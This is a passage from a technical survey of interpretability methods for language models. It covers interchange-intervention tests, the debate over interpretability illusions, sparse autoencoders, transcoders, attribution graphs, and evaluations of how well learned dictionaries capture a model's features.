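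The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task. One has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit. Suppose the base price is $0.50, which is below its lower limit, and the variable's value is replaced with the value from a source whose price is above its own lower limit. If Alpaca uses this algorithm, its answer should change from no to yes.

| Variables in the algorithm | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
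|---|---|---|
| Price above lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Price above lower limit; price below upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the two limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two algorithms fit much better than the others. They are compatible, because the second only adds a variable to the first. The differences between scores matter more than the scores, since even the rejected algorithms reached 0.70. Successful variables needed only 5–10% of the dimensions.

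The rotation for a layer has 16.8 million entries, so it could overfit. To check for this, the researchers trained a rotation on one price range ($5.49 to $8.49) and tested it on another ($2.51 to $5.51). IIA was 0.95, as high as before. Rotations also transferred to prompts with irrelevant text in front and to prompts asking for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", with an IIA of 0.83 in both cases.

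As a control, the researchers ran the method on a model of the same design with random weights. IIA reached 69% at some positions, compared with 66% for always giving the most frequent label, and fell to zero in every transfer test. They even found directions that made this model answer "dog" and "give". High IIA on familiar prompts is therefore not enough to show that a model implements the proposed explanation, and the transfer tests are the strongest evidence that Alpaca does.

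### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, objected that a swap can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers (x, 0, x), then adds the third to twice the second, so its output is x. The first number varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and the second would affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

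If the base is 1 and the source is 5, their hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the network outputs 5, as it would if the swap had replaced the third number. This happens because the first number differs between the runs, and the swap uses that difference to change the second number, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction that records which of the two names comes first, searching both an MLP layer that contributes little to the known circuit and the residual stream just after it. The MLP's second matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activations can't affect its output. In the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if it doesn't affect where the three name-mover heads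 attend. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output (above 100%, the wrong name leads on average) and how often the answer changed.

| What the researchers swapped | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers changed | Stream: preference lost | Stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
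| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect depended on dimensions that the rest of the network doesn't use, and swapping the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-number network, everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal. But the output weights cancel part of that number's direction, so that part counts as disconnected. Swapping only the remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the right direction would count as an illusion.

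Wu and colleagues also argued that changing only 4% of answers means DAS found nothing in the MLP. The preference score can fall by half without any answer changing, for example if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score, arguing that several components often share a signal, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction overfits and matches only a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer.

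Part of the disagreement is about what to call a mechanism. One can also describe the MLP as holding two signals that normally cancel, with the swap changing only one of them. Wu and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the network's structure. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs as part of their real computation. In support of their view, they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and could still find a direction, with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that training put the variable there. This result doesn't count against DAS in the residual stream, where both groups found the variable. Geiger was a co-author of the conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

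In their reply, Wu and colleagues also compared different units. In the layer where the name-position variable mainly appears, they found it in the residual stream with an IIA of about 70%, while each attention head alone had an IIA of 0%. Together, the two heads already known to carry the variable reached less than 20%.

### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS searches only rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, if swaps use only values that arise from actual inputs. The proof has five assumptions:

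- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third matter most. Each input produces unique activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables. A swap then mixes coordinates from two runs, and the map can send this mixture to any activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only provides the output, much like a lookup table.

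Putnam and Searle raised a similar problem in philosophy when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that philosophers had presumed stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would block such arguments. The theorem shows that causal requirements don't block them if the translation is unrestricted.

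Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using an invertible neural network in place of the rotation. On the equality task, rotations had failed in the third layer, but the non-linear map did almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers that had apparently shown where the variables sit under DAS disappeared. The non-linear map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights. For the indirect-object task, they used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and an algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. At every model size, the map reached 100% IIA even on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task at all. In the largest model, rotations approached a perfect fit only as the model learned the task.

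The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. For one of the equality algorithms, which stores only the first object, IIA stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small. The indirect-object map failed when the test sentences contained names not seen in training.

Restricting the map to linear functions blocks the proof and makes a good fit somewhat informative again. But this assumes that the network stores its variables along directions, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some variables in other ways. They call this a dilemma because a linear map may miss such variables, while an unrestricted map may find variables the network doesn't use. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy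 against its complexity.

A good fit is weaker evidence when the map is more flexible. If single neurons match an algorithm, the search had little room to create the match, but searching only single neurons would have missed the variables in the 20-degree network. Even rotations can be too flexible. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS couldn't raise IIA on small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A good fit is therefore informative only if the same kind of map fails on an untrained network and the fitted map succeeds on inputs unlike those used to train it.

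### Developments in 2026

Researchers still use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses rotations to study how a Llama model adds numbers, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen a vector. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis, but the score alone can't support that conclusion.

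After running DAS, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates inputs that the algorithm explains from inputs that it explains poorly, a difference that an average score hides. It links two inputs if swapping the variable works in both directions, then looks for groups in which nearly all inputs are linked. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. That requires a stricter definition, which assigns each variable its own block and allows no overlap between blocks.

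Linear maps can also fail outright. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes using Boundless DAS to search two versions of a language model for the carry digit in addition. On held-out problems, swaps produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. Such failures show that a rotation can't make every hypothesis fit, but they don't show that the model has no carry variable. Wu and colleagues noted in *Interpretability at Scale* that a model may store a variable non-linearly or use an algorithm that researchers haven't tested.

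## Learning a dictionary of features from activations

Dictionary learning searches a layer's activations for a set of directions such that each activation can be rebuilt from only a few of them. Unlike distributed alignment search, it doesn't require researchers to propose a variable first, and they work out what the directions mean afterwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on activations recorded from the model while the model's weights stay frozen.

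### The sparse autoencoder

An encoder turns an activation vector a into a much longer list z, and a decoder tries to rebuild a from that list:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. The rebuilt vector â is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by the latent's activation, plus the constants c. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, gave their SAEs 46,080 latents for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

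loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second encourages sparsity by penalizing the latents' total activation, multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher sets. It doesn't penalize the number of active latents (L0) directly because that number changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Braun and colleagues also fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

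For example, suppose the dictionary has three directions, P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (0.8, 0.6), and the activation to rebuild is (5, 3).

| Active latents | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | L0 | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 34 | 0 | 34 | 34 |
| R at 5.8 | (4.64, 3.48) | 0.36 | 1 | 6.16 | 23.56 |
| R at 5, P at 1 | (5, 3) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
| P at 5, Q at 3 | (5, 3) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 32 |

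An exact copy with two latents has the lowest loss of these options at the lower penalty, but at the higher penalty the loss is lower with R alone, despite a small error. The penalty also distorts the activations that remain. At λ = 4, the best value for R alone is 3.8 instead of 5.8, which lowers the loss to 19.56 but raises the squared error to 4.36.

A top-k SAE avoids this distortion. It keeps the k largest latents, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. With k = 1 it could use R at 5.8, and with k = 2 it could rebuild (5, 3) exactly.

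A real encoder has to compute every latent in one step, so it can't compare combinations as the table does. This can matter when features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical results on how wide a layer must be for its features to be readable. A search over sparse combinations can succeed when the width grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once, while a single linear map needs the width to grow nearly as the square of that number. An SAE's encoder adds a ReLU to a linear map, so neither result describes it exactly.

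Training finds the directions and the rule for activating them, but the researcher chooses the layer, the dictionary size and the sparsity penalty λ (or the number of active latents, k). The method also assumes that the layer represents features as directions that add up, and that few features are present at once. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent, which would make it a lookup table.

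### Training on the model's output

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well and still miss the part the model uses. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A latent along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of only 1 but loses everything those layers use. Training with the standard loss still favors it over a latent along (0, 1), which keeps what the layers use but leaves a squared error of 100.

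Braun and colleagues therefore changed the target. Their end-to-end SAE puts â into the model in place of a, runs the remaining layers, and compares the final probabilities with the original ones:

loss = KL(original output, output with â) + λ · (sum of the entries of z).

The table compares three SAEs trained on the residual stream before GPT-2 small's layer 6. The model's own cross-entropy loss was 3.139.

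| Training target | Active latents (L0) | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Model output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Model output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard SAE needed two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end one to reach almost the same loss. More training data or a larger dictionary didn't noticeably close the gap. Many of the standard SAE's latents therefore represented variation in the activations that had little effect on the model's predictions. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

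But the end-to-end SAE rebuilt the activations of later layers much worse than the standard one. The model was arriving at similar predictions from different intermediate values, and possibly by a different computation. This is why Braun and colleagues trained the third SAE, whose loss includes an extra term,

β · (average of ‖a_k − â_k‖² over later layers k),

where a_k is the original activation at layer k and â_k is the one that follows from the replacement. Its errors in the last layers were close to the standard SAE's, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. The added term makes a detour less likely but can't exclude one. It may also bring back some latents that matter little to the output.

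### Imitating an MLP layer

All three kinds of SAE describe activations at one place in the model, but not how an MLP turns one set of latents into the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why this step is hard to describe. An SAE latent is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A circuit that includes all these neurons is too large to understand, while one that approximates their behavior on a single input may not apply to other inputs.

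They used transcoders instead. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input x and has to predict the MLP's output y:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z), where z = ReLU(Wx + b) and ŷ = Dz + c.

Because the latents replace the neurons, connections between layers are easy to calculate. Suppose one latent writes (2, −1) to the residual stream and a latent in a later layer reads along (1, 1). The weight between them is 2 − 1 = 1 for any text. If the first latent's activation is 3, it directly contributes 3 to the second. Since the weight is fixed and only the activation varies with the text, Dunefsky and colleagues can use the weights to study circuits beyond single prompts. On models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

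The fixed weights are harder to use in large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues found large weights between latents that never activate together. These weights are interference and have no effect in practice. Weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two latents are active together made more of the connections interpretable. But this weighting also hides inhibition, because a latent is seldom active at the same time as one it reliably suppresses.

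A transcoder is trained to match one layer's output, but a closer match there does not always keep the model's final output closer to the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that, in the language model Gemma 3 4B, transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output better than a layer reduced to its most active neurons. But when followed by a trained linear map, those neurons gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did.

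### Making the connections sparse

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the original MLP and trained two top-k SAEs around it, one on its input and one on its output. Sparse latents on each side don't guarantee a simple relationship between them, because every output latent could depend on every active input latent. The researchers therefore penalised the dependencies too:

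loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) · (sum of the absolute entries of J).

J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one output latent changes with one input latent.

The matrix W from the first section's worked example, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), shows what the penalty does. If both dictionaries use the ordinary coordinates, J is W itself, and its four entries are all non-zero and sum to 8. If both instead use the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, the layer multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 2. J then has two non-zero entries, which sum to 6, and each output latent depends on only one input latent.

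Computing J in full would be impractical because a typical training batch would need about a trillion entries. But with k = 32, only 32 latents are active on each side, so at most 1,024 entries matter for any one token. Farnik and colleagues also derived a direct formula for these entries. Training a pair of SAEs took about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE.

On Pythia models, the method made J much sparser with only a small loss in reconstruction, and automated interpretability scores stayed about the same. The derivatives also stayed accurate for larger changes. When the researchers lowered an input latent by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the derivative predicted the size of the output's response almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. As a control, they repeated the training on models with random weights. J was less sparse in these models, and the penalty increased its sparsity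 less, which suggests that the sparse connections partly reflect what the model learned.

These connections run through the real MLP, so Jacobian SAEs avoid one risk of transcoders, which can reproduce a layer's outputs through a different computation. But the dictionaries still omit part of the MLP's input and output, the method covers one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues found the connected pairs difficult to interpret properly.

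### Cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues took transcoders in another direction and covered every MLP at once. In their cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = sum over layers m ≤ ℓ of D_{m→ℓ} z_m,

and the loss adds up ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a latent becomes more active, so it comes closer to counting latents than the simple sum does.

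Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to several layers, give shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. Cross-layer transcoders replaced the chain with latents in the first layer. However, the ordinary transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other across layers, and the cross-layer transcoders didn't show this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the shorter explanation is unfaithful to the model's mechanism.

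The table puts all these objectives in one notation.

| Method | Loss, apart from the sparsity penalty on latents | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | ‖a − â‖² | Activations at one layer |
| End-to-end SAE | KL of the final output | Model output (output faithfulness) |
| End-to-end SAE with later layers | KL + β · average ‖a_k − â_k‖² | Model output and later activations |
| Transcoder | ‖y − ŷ‖², computed from x | Output of one MLP |
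| Jacobian SAEs | ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + penalty on J | Activations on both sides of one MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Sum of ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² | Outputs of all MLPs |

None of these losses measures mechanistic faithfulness directly, so researchers have to test for it after training. Parameter faithfulness doesn't apply.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used the cross-layer transcoder to trace how a model answers a particular prompt. They first built a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's latents for all the MLP neurons. This model drifts from the original when run by itself, because small errors build up from layer to layer.

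To trace a single prompt, they therefore make three changes:

1. They record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a fixed correction. If the real output is (5, 3) and the prediction is (4.5, 3.2), the correction is (0.5, −0.2). In the graph this becomes an error node.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, so each head mixes information from earlier positions in the proportions it used in the original run.
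3. They freeze the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream.

The result is a local replacement model, which matches the original only on the given input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes.

Freezing these parts leaves the latents' own activation function as the only nonlinearity, so the input to any latent is a plain sum of contributions. Each contribution becomes an edge in the attribution graph:

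edge from s to t = (activation of s) · (weight from s to t).

The weight includes every route from s to t that runs through the residual stream and the frozen heads without passing through another latent. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to one stops there.

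Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers remove nodes with little influence on the output. They then group similar latents by hand. For instance, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but in a prompt about an acronym all three supplied the letter D.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

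The graph contained both an indirect path and a more direct one from Dallas to Austin. In the indirect path, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and these combined with latents for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

The researchers then tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the latents for naming a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital led to outputs that weren't capitals. The researchers also took California latents from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

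The swap resembles an interchange intervention, except that nobody had to propose a variable for the state beforehand. It is good evidence that the model uses such a variable on this prompt, but weaker evidence for the details of the graph, because the researchers changed whole groups of latents and pushed suppressed ones to negative values, which latents never take in normal use. Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

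### How much of the model the graphs cover

Without corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out easy prompts, where the original model was more than 80% confident, and prompts that the original model got wrong.

With corrections the output always matches, so the question becomes how much of it depends on error nodes. Two scores measure this. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and latents instead of errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. On one representative prompt the results were:

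| Replacement | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The second score is lower because errors can enter at every step. If 80% of each node's input is explained, a two-step path is free of errors 64% of the time (0.8²), and a four-step path 41% of the time. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage may therefore come from its shorter paths, which could also make it unfaithful.

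Making a graph readable lowers its coverage further. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default graph, with 55 nodes, had a completeness of 0.70.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs' mechanisms by ablating latents in the original model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They then perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

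Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. In one failure, the prompt used scrambled spelling to disguise a request for malicious software. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the model's refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive latents, though a latent's inactivity can matter. For example, Haiku answers questions about familiar people partly because other latents suppress its latents for being unable to answer.

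### Adding attention

The frozen attention patterns also leave part of the computation unexplained. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph traced this answer to the earlier "Sally", but did not show why the model attended there.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. A head decides how much to attend to an earlier token by computing a score from the residual stream at both positions. If SAEs split each stream into latents, the score splits into pairs:

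score = sum over i and j of zᵢ · z′ⱼ · (dᵢᵀ M d′ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors.

Here zᵢ and dᵢ are a latent's activation and direction at the current position, z′ⱼ and d′ⱼ are a latent's activation and direction at the earlier position, and M is the head's matrix. If each position has 100 active latents, there are 10,000 pairs, which researchers can rank by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to every edge to find out which scores need explaining.

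In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle latents on "Sally" from these heads' scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. They asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow, expecting it to work out the banana's colour and then compare that with the colour in the question. They found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was right, and others when it was wrong. Replacing a yellow latent with a red one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

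Kamath and colleagues used SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, because tracing heads between distant transcoder latents involves too many possible paths. As a result, the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. Another limitation is that the pairs explain a head's score for one token but not how that score compares with its scores for other tokens, which determines where the head attends.

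By April 2026, researchers had begun to replace attention as well. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe the OpenMOSS group's "complete replacement models", which combine transcoders with a learned attention layer of many simple, rarely active heads. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3, their graphs include attention nodes and list the pairs of latents that make each node attend to a given position. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead divide the space in which a head compares two positions into a few interpretable low-rank parts. Attention is high when the two positions align within these parts.

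Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods for grouping nodes, but none could produce all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) later introduced a pipeline that clusters nodes by their attribution profiles and writes a description of each cluster. Its experiments use graphs of MLP neurons, though it can work with other units. For graphs built from learned latents, Barez and colleagues still list the cost of training the latents and dependence on their quality as main limitations.

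## What tests of learned dictionaries found

The losses in the previous section reward a dictionary for rebuilding activations or outputs from few latents. They don't measure whether people can do anything useful with the latents, or whether a second training run would find the same ones. Researchers have tested both, with mixed results.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best evidence that latents are useful in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and built circuits from the latents. The circuits can include error nodes as well as latents, so the graph still describes the whole model.

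To score a node, the researchers estimate how the output would change if the node took its value from a second prompt, such as "The teachers" instead of "The teacher". The basic estimate is

effect ≈ (slope of the output with respect to the node) · (value on second prompt − value on first).

A single gradient calculation gives the slopes for all nodes. Marks and colleagues used a slower, more accurate version that calculates them at ten points between the two values.

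On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the nodes included error nodes, each of which is a whole vector, and removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The "neurons" also included coordinates of the residual stream, which there is little reason to expect to be meaningful. The circuits that the researchers labelled by hand accounted for less of the performance. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", followed by "does" or "do", a circuit of 86 nodes recovered 21%.

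They then used a circuit to correct a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, that was meant to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in its training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could rely on gender and still match every label. With a method called SHIFT, the researchers found the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, inspected its 67 latents, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.

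The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced test set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores it. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
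| 55 latents removed, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used balanced labels. The researchers tried to do the same with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For the baseline in the second row, they instead chose which neurons to remove by their measured effect on gender. This baseline used information that SHIFT didn't have, but still did worse.

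This test covers one task in one small model. It also requires only that the latents track gender closely enough for someone to notice and remove it. Latents could do that without being the parts the model computes with.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A learned dictionary only lets people inspect the part of a model's activations that it captures. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

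Papers more often report the share of loss recovered:

1 − (loss with the SAE − original loss) / (loss with the layer's activations ablated − original loss).

Measuring an SAE against ablation makes the damage it causes look smaller, since ablating a layer of the residual stream nearly destroys the model. If the original loss is 3 and ablation raises it to 10, an SAE that recovers 98% of the difference still leaves a loss of 3.14.

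Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Four of them show the trend:

| Latents | Active latents (L0) | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 96.5% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
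| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 98.0% |

Between the last two rows the dictionary grew eightfold, and the unrecovered share fell only from 2.9% to 2.0%.

The GPT-4 figure is from 2024 and covers one SAE at one layer. Other methods, such as end-to-end training, have improved the trade-off between sparsity and loss but haven't removed the loss. Without corrections, the cross-layer transcoders of 2025 still fell well short of the original model's predictions.

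### Larger dictionaries have different latents

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find the model's "true" features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature in it breaks down into others). They tested completeness and atomicity.

To test for completeness, researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent had added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Testing every combination was impractical, so they sorted latents by how closely their directions matched any direction in the smaller SAE. Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE's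 reconstructions were considerably worse on text where it was active. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, as well as merging others.

Many of the remaining latents were finer versions of ones in the smaller SAE, which is how feature splitting is usually described. But some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for every combination, and then a blue square activates only one.

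The sparsity penalty for a blue square is lower when the dictionary has one latent for the combination than when it has separate latents for "blue" and "square". If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one and each has an activation of 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single latent of length one pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with an activation of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

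The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each direction using about 4 of its 2,304 meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

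The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its decomposition omits nearly half of what distinguishes these latents. A model could also use a divisible direction as a unit, for example by combining several properties of Einstein and then using the combination as a whole. The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity, and both come from tests of two models with dictionaries of modest size. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

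### Training twice on the same data

Dictionaries of the same size also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of top-k SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights produced the same pair, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

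The two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Two trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. Training more SAEs continued to produce new latents. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a good description wasn't a reliable sign that the same latent would appear in another run.

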